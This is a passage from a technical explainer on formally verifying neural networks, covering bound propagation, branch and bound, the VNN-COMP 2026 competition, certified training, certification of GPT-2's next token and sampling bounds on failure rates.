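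The loss grows with depth because every layer repeats it on intervals that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with a layer that turns x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Adding the two results gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats the results as independent and returns −4 to 4. If a network applied this layer ten times in a row, without ReLUs, each output would be exactly 32 times one of the inputs and so lie between −32 and 32, but the computed limits would be −1,024 and 1,024.

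Real networks show the same growth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals for part of the calculation in networks with 256 ReLUs per layer. The final limits moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four such layers and by up to 792 in one with six, a change large enough to make the limits useless for proving anything about the output.

One remedy is to split the set of inputs into smaller pieces. If we divide the range of each input into quarters, we get 16 small squares, and interval arithmetic shows that y is at least −0.25 on each of them, which is enough to prove the property. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting every range in half gives 32 pieces for a network with five inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the number of pieces has 925 digits. Splitting the inputs therefore works well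 for small controllers, but for image classifiers verifiers need tighter bounds from the start.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method tracks how each value depends on the inputs. It replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, called a linear relaxation, so that a bound on the output becomes a linear function of the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, which also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. DeepPoly, published soon afterwards, uses much the same relaxation. It gives each node an interval and linear lower and upper bounds in terms of earlier nodes, according to *Formal Verification for Safe Intelligence*.

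CROWN works backwards from the output to the input. In the example it takes these steps.

1. Start from y = h₁ − h₂.
2. Replace h₁ by x₁ + x₂. This is exact, because the first ReLU's input is never negative.
3. Find an upper limit for h₂. An upper limit is the one required, because h₂ has a minus sign in y. The input z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, where the ReLU takes the values 0 and 1. The straight line joining those two points is (z + 1)/2, and the ReLU never rises above it, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.
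4. Substitute this into y, which gives y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.
5. Minimise the result over the allowed inputs. Both inputs have positive coefficients, so the minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = 0, and y ≥ −0.5.

The bound has improved from −1 to −0.5 because x₁ now appears only once, so it can no longer be 0 in one place and 1 in another. The bound still falls short of −0.25.

In general, if a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

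αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In a deeper network, CROWN substitutes one of these lines for every undecided ReLU in the last layer, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, then does the same for the layer before, and so on back to the input. It also has to find l and u for each ReLU, which it can do by treating that ReLU's input as if it were the output of a smaller network.

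The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). In the example this gap is 0.5, equal to the difference between the bound and the true minimum. If the range of z were twice as wide, the gap would be twice as large.

This is why linear bounds also loosen with depth, though more slowly than intervals do. Suppose y fed into another ReLU. Since y is never negative, that ReLU would output y unchanged, and a verifier with exact bounds on y would treat it as linear. But CROWN's bounds on y are −0.5 and 2, so it has to treat the new ReLU as undecided and replace it with lines, which adds a gap of up to 0.4. Errors in early layers thus widen the ranges in later ones, which leaves more ReLUs undecided and makes their gaps larger.

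### Branch and bound

When the bound is too weak, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem on the sign of an undecided ReLU's input and computes new bounds for each case. The example has only one undecided ReLU, so one split is enough. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs its input, so y equals 2x₂ and the bound is 0. Where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so y equals x₁ + x₂ and the bound is also 0. Both cases satisfy y ≥ −0.25, and together they cover every input, so the property holds.

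In a larger network, the verifier sets aside each case whose bound is tight enough to prove the property and splits the rest on another ReLU. The method is complete for ReLU networks because, once no ReLU is undecided, the network is linear within each case and the verifier can compute an exact answer. However, each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest instances.

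Many splits fix the sign of more than one ReLU's input. If the example had a third ReLU with input x₂ − x₁, the split on x₁ − x₂ would fix its sign too. Good bounds also let the verifier finish a case well before every sign is fixed. A verifier's speed therefore depends on how tight its bounds are, how quickly it can compute them, and which ReLU it splits next.

Older tools computed the bounds for each case with a linear programming solver, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. These solvers can handle a condition such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, but they are slow and hard to run on GPUs, the parallel processors used for training networks. CROWN runs well on GPUs but cannot enforce such a condition, because its last step minimises over all allowed inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN overcomes this limitation with two sets of adjustable numbers, α and β.

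The α values are the slopes of the lower lines in the formula above. They play no part in the bound on y, which needs only an upper line for h₂, so consider a different output from the same two ReLUs,

w = h₂ − h₁/2.

Its true minimum is −1, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Here h₂ has a plus sign, so the verifier needs a lower limit for it and uses α(x₁ − x₂):

w ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (α − 0.5)x₁ − (α + 0.5)x₂.

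With α = 1, the smallest value is −1.5, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Lowering α to 0.5 raises the bound to −1, the true minimum. The verifier finds such values by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting every α in the direction that improves the bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

The β values bring the conditions from the splits into the bound. Take the case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Here h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so w = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂. Over the whole square of inputs this can be as low as −1.5, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but that point lies outside the case. Without the condition, the bound is worse than the one that a well-chosen α gave before any split. The remedy is to subtract β(x₁ − x₂) for some β ≥ 0. At every point in the case, x₁ − x₂ is zero or positive, so the subtraction can only lower the expression, and its minimum is still a valid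 lower bound on w:

w ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ − β(x₁ − x₂) = (0.5 − β)x₁ + (β − 1.5)x₂.

At β = 0 this gives −1.5 again. At β = 0.5 it gives −1, the exact minimum. The subtracted term makes the expression larger at points outside the case, so they no longer determine the minimum. In the other case, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the output w is −(x₁ + x₂)/2 and the bound is −1 even without a β term.

The β values also expose cases that contain no inputs. Suppose that another ReLU had the input x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and that the verifier reached a case with x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0. No input meets both conditions. With the same β for each, the added terms are

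β(x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5β,

so the bound rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier can drop the case. Wang and colleagues note that CROWN with splitting alone is not complete, because it cannot recognise such empty cases.

With the limits on intermediate values held fixed, the best choice of α and β provably gives the same bound as the linear programming solver. In practice, α,β-CROWN can do better because it can tighten the intermediate limits at the same time. Its main advantage is speed. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, its underlying library can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass on a GPU.

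Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using 100 robustness properties per network and a one-hour limit for each. On one network, an older verifier based on linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. Branch and bound with the new bounds took 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It examined about 200 times as many cases in a twentieth of the time, which suggests that computing quick bounds on many cases can work better than computing slow ones on a few. With the same bounds but a simpler rule for choosing which ReLU to split next, the average was 226 seconds.

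Splitting can make a very large difference. For one network trained to recognise handwritten digits, CROWN or DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 1% of 200 test images, while branch and bound with α and β proved it for 70.5%. No verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or attacks had found counterexamples for them. Most of CROWN's failures therefore came from loose bounds, not from weaknesses in the network.

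Current verifiers add further techniques. Those in α,β-CROWN include cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of values, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also solve a mixed-integer program, using its own bounds as the limits in the constraints. NeuralSAT records combinations of ReLU signs that led to a contradiction and skips later cases that contain them. PyRAT and CORA carry zonotopes through the network. These symmetric shapes can lean in several directions, so they preserve some of the links between values that intervals lose.

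### What attention layers add

Language models are transformers, a family of networks whose attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values.

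In a ReLU network, the program multiplies variables only by fixed weights. In attention it multiplies variables by each other, first queries by keys and then weights by values. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 as before. Their product is x₁² − x₂², which is never below −1. Intervals give a limit of −2. For linear limits, a verifier can use the fact that a ≥ 0 and b ≥ −1, so a(b + 1) is never negative and

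ab ≥ −a.

In the same way, a ≤ 2 and b ≤ 1 imply that (2 − a)(1 − b) is never negative, so

ab ≥ a + 2b − 2.

Adding three quarters of the first inequality to one quarter of the second gives ab ≥ −x₂ − 0.5, so ab ≥ −1.5. No other combination of these two inequalities gives a tighter lower bound.

Splitting also helps less with products than with ReLUs, because a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split on the sign of its input, while a product remains curved on every piece, however small. Halving the ranges of both factors cuts the largest error of the linear limits to a quarter, and the verifier has to keep splitting until the error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds. It may never finish if the property holds with no margin.

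Softmax uses exponentials and a division to produce weights that sum to 1. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. When both tokens have a value of 1, the layer's output is exactly 1, but bounding the weights separately gives a range of 0.24 to 1.76. A better relaxation has to preserve the relationship between the weights, and there can be many weights. A text of 1,000 tokens can require up to a million scores in each of a layer's attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel.

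Branch and bound can handle these functions. α,β-CROWN does so with an extension called GenBaB, which can split the range of any curved step, not only the sign of a ReLU's input. Its developers still test this on small networks. Ladner and colleagues describe two of these, which are transformers for classifying images, with two and three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. To make them easier to verify, the developers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training.

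### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex come from a prototype of a system called ACAS Xu. Its designers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. They then trained the 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both. Six layers with 300 ReLUs in total then produce scores for five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

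Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, among them the following. The times are averages per network, calculated from their totals.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 2.7 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 minutes and 5 minutes |
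| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| Other aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network tested | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The completed checks of all ten properties took a total of about ten days of computing. Reluplex made more than 1.5 million splits for the property in the first row, but it never nested more than 69 splits for any property, far below the worst case of 300. Without this reduction, none of the proofs would have been feasible.

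One of the ten turned out to be a poor specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks. Katz and colleagues reported that this behavior was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

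They also tested local robustness around five inputs, and the proofs took longer for larger regions. For one input, proving that the advice stays the same within a distance of 0.01 took 6 seconds. The proof took 221 seconds at 0.025, 22 minutes at 0.05, and four hours at 0.1. A larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided and widens the ranges of those that were already undecided.

These queries are now routine. The 2026 competition included 186 of them, covering all ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled every query, including all those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on each of the first 45 queries, which appear to test the property in the first row of the table. That is several thousand times faster than Reluplex's average.

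Some of that gain is due to hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU. But nnenum, a verifier that used 64 ordinary processors in parallel and no GPU, took between 1 and 78 seconds on the same 45 queries, so better algorithms must account for much of it. Branching remains essential even on networks this small. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN bounds with tuned α values, but never branches. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

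## How large a network can be verified today, and for which properties?

The best evidence of what current verifiers can handle comes from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2026 the winning tool settled 94% of the questions in the main track. At least nine in ten of those questions concerned networks with fewer than ten million parameters, and most of the larger networks had only a few inputs that could vary. Results on language models are much weaker, and the most ambitious one, on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, is not a strict proof.

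### The 2026 competition

The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. Related questions form a benchmark, and every benchmark counts equally towards the final score. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points.

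The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Many are about whether an image classifier keeps its label when the pixels change slightly. Others come from engineering, such as a set of networks that predict how to run a power grid, where the verifier has to show that the predictions nearly satisfy the physical constraints. Another set estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, and more wear should never raise the estimate. Other benchmarks include controllers that must keep a machine stable, networks that look up database entries, and artificial problems whose answers the organisers know in advance.

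Thirteen tools took part. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
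| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a problem into cases, found 85% as many counterexamples as the competition's winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most false properties in the competition are therefore easy to refute with a standard attack, and more sophisticated methods are useful mainly for proving the true ones.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year, when seven tools competed, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up in 2026 was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It finished 56 questions behind a verifier that several universities have developed over many years, and it gave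 no wrong answers. Its ingredients are mostly known ones, such as zonotopes, adjustable slopes and branch and bound. AI has clearly made it much cheaper to build a good verifier. It is less clear that this moves the limit on network size, since Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN use similar methods and ended up with nearly the same total.

The 94% covers questions that specialists consider worth attempting, so it is not the chance of settling a question about an arbitrary network. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the tool teams vote for it. The time limits for a benchmark are supposed to total no more than six hours, which discourages questions that need days. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but it made several of its benchmarks harder by removing images that simple bounds could already handle.

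### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest version of GPT-2. Its inclusion does not show that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general. This table lists the size of some of the networks and the number of inputs that vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
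|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | A stability condition holds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box gets the same label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a small change to every pixel |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The label survives a small change to every pixel |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The output stays above or below a number |
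| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The object in the image is at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | The label stays the same |

The lattice networks have few enough inputs for a verifier to split the input ranges. They also have many zero weights, because their designer stacked separate calculations into one network to suit the verification tools. Both features make the networks much easier to verify than you would expect from their parameter counts.

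Some of the 18 questions about VGG-16 let only one pixel vary, which means three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the first layer, 64 filters each look at patches of three by three pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million outputs. The verifier can compute all the others exactly by running the network as usual. The affected region grows in later layers, but very few numbers are uncertain at the start. Other VGG-16 questions let all 150,528 colour values vary, and these are far harder although the network is the same.

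The two small vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16 and label about 60% of test images correctly. All 3,072 colour values of an image can change at once, each by at most ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The competition includes these questions because they are difficult. The attention layers multiply uncertain values by each other, and the α,β-CROWN team had already removed the images on which simpler bounds succeed.

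Some of the other allowed changes are even smaller. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and a proof shows that they recognise the same object after a movement this small.

ReluSplitter shows most directly that networks computing the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Given a network and a property, this program replaces ReLUs whose sign the verifier could easily determine with ReLUs whose sign is undecided. The new network computes exactly the same function, but the property takes longer to prove. For a given verifier, verification time depends on how many inputs vary and by how much, how many ReLUs this leaves undecided, and how close the property comes to being false. Parameter count influences some of these factors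 but doesn't determine them.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

If the same function can be easy or hard to verify, a developer can try to train a network that is easy. Take two formulas with inputs between 0 and 1:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂),

b = ReLU(x₁).

Both a and b always equal x₁. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds of 0 and 1 for b, but looser bounds of −1 and 2 for a. Ordinary training compares outputs with the right answers, so it does not favor b.

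Certified training supplies a reason by putting the bounds into the training objective. A common version works like this:

1. Take a training image and consider every image within distance ε of it.
2. Push intervals through the network to get a lower limit for the score of the correct label and upper limits for all the other scores.
3. Compute the training error as if the network had produced this worst combination of scores.
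4. Adjust the weights to reduce that error, and repeat with the next images.

The network learns to classify the whole region correctly, with weights that keep the intervals narrow. Used alone, this objective lowers accuracy a lot, because it penalises loose intervals as well as real mistakes. Newer methods therefore combine it with the error on altered images found by an attack. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with one such method, MTL-IBP, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

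| Images and ε | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
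| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the proved cases, since the property might hold in any case that timed out. The third column is usually called standard accuracy and the fourth certified accuracy.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels. Requiring robustness to changes of 2/255 reduces accuracy to about 84%. Requiring it for changes of 8/255 reduces accuracy to 57%, with a proof for little more than a third of the images, even though such a change is only about 3% of the brightness range and hardly affects what a person sees. This is a very large loss of accuracy for a developer who needs an accurate classifier, and it explains why certified networks remain mostly a research subject.

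At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it might be the more robust of the two, because α,β-CROWN timed out on more than twice as many of its cases as on the other network's. Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the time limit, using about 35 days of computing without an answer, even though the networks' training was meant to make proofs easy. Ladner and colleagues include 18 of these unsettled cases in the 2026 competition.

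### What a region of sentences contains

Images suit verifiers because images with similar pixel values usually show the same thing. Text has no such natural measure of similarity. A language model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and other programs can do the same for a whole sentence. A verifier can consider all the points near an embedding, but few of them, if any, correspond to actual text.

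The competition's safeNLP benchmark, by Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and two co-authors, is designed to use a better region. It draws on two collections of sentences. One contains ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human, which matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose what they are. The other contains medical questions. For each relevant sentence, the researchers generate variants by altering letters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. Sentence-BERT turns the variants into embeddings, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers each. The region is the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings. The verifier has to prove that a small network with 128 ReLUs gives every point in the box the correct label.

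This box fits the paraphrases better than a ball of fixed size would. A ball large enough to include a distant paraphrase extends equally far in every other direction and may include sentences that mean something else. For example, "take this with food" and "take this without food" share nearly all their words, and an encoder may place them close together although they give opposite advice. A ball small enough to exclude the second sentence may also exclude "have a meal when you take this", so there may be no radius that works.

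Boxes have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose each embedding had two numbers, with "are you a robot?" at (0, 0) and "am I talking to a machine?" at (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0), which might be the embedding of "do you like robots?". If so, a classifier that gets all three sentences right must fail the specification. In 30 dimensions, a box has about a billion corners, and a few dozen paraphrases cannot come near most of them. The verifier has to cover points that no sentence produces. A paraphrase that wasn't used to build the box may also fall outside it, and then the proof doesn't apply to that paraphrase.

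The proof also leaves out Sentence-BERT. It covers the small network that receives the embedding, so the result holds for a new sentence only if Sentence-BERT happens to put that sentence in the box. This is how one can get a formal guarantee for a guardrail classifier, a filter that screens the prompts or answers of a large language model, without verifying the large model. In the simplest case, the filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding,

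s(e) = w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ + c,

and flags the text if s(e) is positive. For a single weighted sum, interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest value over a box in a fraction of a second, whether the encoder has a million parameters or a trillion.

Such a guarantee rules out gaps that a test on individual prompts could miss, inside a region where known harmful prompts lie. But an attacker trying to get past the filter will look for wording that moves the embedding out of that region. To rule this out, the verifier would have to include the encoder and consider all harmful texts, and nobody has a formula that defines which texts are harmful.

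### Certifying GPT-2's next token

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply verification to a complete language model, the small version of GPT-2. OpenAI released it in 2019, and it has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The property covers one next token for one prompt, and it holds if the highest-scoring token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings changes by up to ε.

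Bounding all 50,257 scores precisely would take too long, so the method treats the leading tokens and the rest differently. For the 20 tokens with the highest scores, it computes how fast each score changes with the numbers in the embeddings. This gives a linear approximation, to which the method adds an allowance for curvature. It then checks that the leading token stays ahead of the other 19 throughout the region. Every remaining score is the product of the model's final internal vector h and a fixed vector v for that token. Such a score can rise by at most

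‖v‖ · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where x₀ is the original prompt's embedding and x is the changed one. If the leading token's lowest score exceeds all of these upper limits, it remains first in the whole vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues tested 50 prompts at each of three sizes of change, taking about 22 seconds per prompt. They also searched for counterexamples using random changes and a standard attack.

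| ε | Certified by the method | No counterexample found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The weak point is the estimate of how far h can move. Nobody has a tight formula for this distance across 12 layers, so the method measures it for 20 random changes and doubles the largest result. An earlier version multiplied by 1.5 instead and wrongly certified two cases in which the attack then changed the top token. The larger factor removed both errors and lowered the rate at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

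The bound is not a proof, because its factor was chosen for surviving an attack. In the tests of GPT-2's inner layers, prompts had eight tokens, which gives 6,144 numbers that can vary and a region with 2⁶¹⁴⁴ corners. The largest movement among 20 samples may be far below the true maximum. The allowance for curvature also rests on samples. Zhang and colleagues reply that they found no counterexample to any of their current certificates, and that a strict formula exists as a fallback. The lack of counterexamples is good evidence, but it is still a form of testing. On a toy transformer, the strict formula gave a value at least 75 times the sampled one, and in one case about 2,000 times. They take this gap as support for the sampled value, but it doesn't show that the sampled value is a valid upper limit. With the strict formula, the method would probably certify very little on GPT-2.

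Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. The embeddings of the two closest tokens differed by 0.030 in at least one number, 30 times the change allowed at ε = 0.001, so a region of that size around a BERT-tiny prompt contains no text except the prompt itself. Running the model once would show what it does with that text, so the certificate is useful only against an attacker who can alter the embeddings directly, such as someone who holds the weights. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same measurement for GPT-2.

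The results on GPT-2's first attention layer are more reliable because they use formulas throughout. The property is which token an attention head gives the most weight. Earlier research had identified two heads in this layer that attend to repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, and with ε = 0.0005, one head provably kept giving the most weight to the same token in all 60, while the method could certify the other head in only one sentence. This is a finding about how GPT-2 works internally, and it doesn't establish what the model can do.

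Certification becomes harder with depth and width. At ε = 0.001, the method certified 70% of such attention targets in the first layer and 48% in the second, where it again relies on samples. The search found no counterexample for 73% and 78% of targets, respectively, so most of the shortfall in the second layer comes from the method's own limits. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 13.5% of targets, while the search found no counterexample for 83%. Each prompt took about 45 minutes.

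Other groups are working on the bounds themselves. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two families of adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes for a ReLU. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (2026) comes from the team behind NeuralSAT. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as intervals or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose a network's values.

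### Smaller questions and more memory

Another way to apply verification to a language model is to ask a narrower question. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) starts with one behaviour, such as choosing between two names to complete a sentence, along with a finite list of inputs and a few candidate answers. He extracts a circuit, the part of the network that appears to produce this behaviour, and translates claims about it into a form that a solver can check. The solver can establish that the circuit makes the same choices among the candidates as the reference model, or that removing a particular connection would change a choice.

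These exact statements replace the usual practice of judging an explanation by a few examples. Their main limit is that they cover only a finite list of inputs, so the proof doesn't extend to a sentence outside that list. At the scale of GPT-2, the solver checks a part built for the purpose instead of the model's original mechanism. The proof applies to GPT-2 only to the extent that this part behaves like the original, and proving that for all inputs would be as hard as the problem Somani set out to avoid.

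Verifiers that keep the whole network soon run out of memory. For every value it is bounding, a method like CROWN stores one coefficient for each value in an earlier layer, besides the weights. For eight tokens of GPT-2, a full table of coefficients linking one layer to the input has 6,144 × 6,144 entries and takes about 150 megabytes. With 1,000 tokens, it would take about 2.4 terabytes. The weights are seldom the main problem. VGG-16's weights take up about half a gigabyte, and the GPU that most competitors chose has 24 gigabytes.

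Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread this burden across GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of a layer's tables and does part of the calculation, and the GPUs then combine their results. With fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a share of every layer, and the GPUs assemble a complete layer only when they need it. Both let a verifier load networks that would not fit on one device. But because the tables grow with the square of a layer's width, eight GPUs can hold layers only about 2.8 times as wide as one GPU can, and the extra memory does not tighten loose bounds.

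Long texts also loosen the bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines small text classifiers that read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. It measures the verifier's tolerance, the largest change to an early token for which it can still prove that the predicted class stays the same. In GRUs and LSTMs, two older designs that use gates to control the memory, interval bounds collapsed as the distance to the token grew. Zonotopes did somewhat better. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, they kept at least a tenth of their original tolerance on 24% of documents for the LSTM but on none for the GRU.

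Two models with a simpler memory did not have this problem. Each number in their memory depends on its own previous value, multiplied by a factor that is never negative. If a number lies between l and u, multiplying it by 0.9 puts it between 0.9l and 0.9u, so the bounds lose no precision. For long texts, choosing an architecture that suits the verifier may therefore help more than improving the verifier. But this restricts the design of the model, and the developers of the largest language models have not accepted that restriction.

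### The distance to a frontier model

A language model with 500 billion parameters is about 4,000 times the size of the small GPT-2 and seven million times the size of the competition's vision transformers. It also reads and writes much longer texts. If each token independently had GPT-2's 92% chance of a certificate at ε = 0.001, about one answer in 4,000 would have certificates for all of its first 100 tokens. Faster hardware and AI-written verifiers will narrow this gap, but the computation needed for a proof can grow much faster than the network.

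The gap in the kinds of properties verified will be harder to close. Nearly all of these results show that an output stays the same, or within a range, when the input changes a little. This robustness doesn't require the output to be correct, so GPT-2's certificates would still be valid if its top token were wrong every time.

Claims that a model cannot do a task under any prompt also cover far more inputs, because thousands of tokens can vary at once. If only one token of a prompt can vary, a developer can test every case with 50,257 runs of GPT-2 and needs no verifier. Two varying tokens require 2.5 billion runs and three require more than 100 trillion, so beyond that point only a proof could cover every case. A proof over a region around the embeddings would do so only if the region reached from one token to another. In BERT-tiny, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour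 is 0.106, which is 53 times the ε at which GPT-2's certification rate had already fallen to 40%.

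## Can one prove how often a model succeeds or fails?

Most claims about capabilities concern rates, such as a model solving 60% of a set of tasks or giving dangerous help less than once in a million requests. Testers can bound such a rate for a model of any size by sampling, but the bound may be wrong if the sample is unlucky, and it covers only inputs like those sampled. A proof based on the model's weights avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, but such proofs exist only for very small networks. Some researchers therefore try to estimate rates from the weights without proving them.

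### Counting failures in a sample

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the distribution of interest. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester does see none, every p that would make this outcome less than 5% likely can be ruled out. The cutoff is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

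p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials. At 99% confidence, the same one-in-a-million bound takes about 4.6 million. A single failure in three million trials raises the 95% bound to about 1.6 in a million. The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, extends the calculation to any number of failures and gives a lower limit as well as an upper one. A 95% confidence level means that, of all the testers who use the method, at most about one in twenty will get a bound that is too low.

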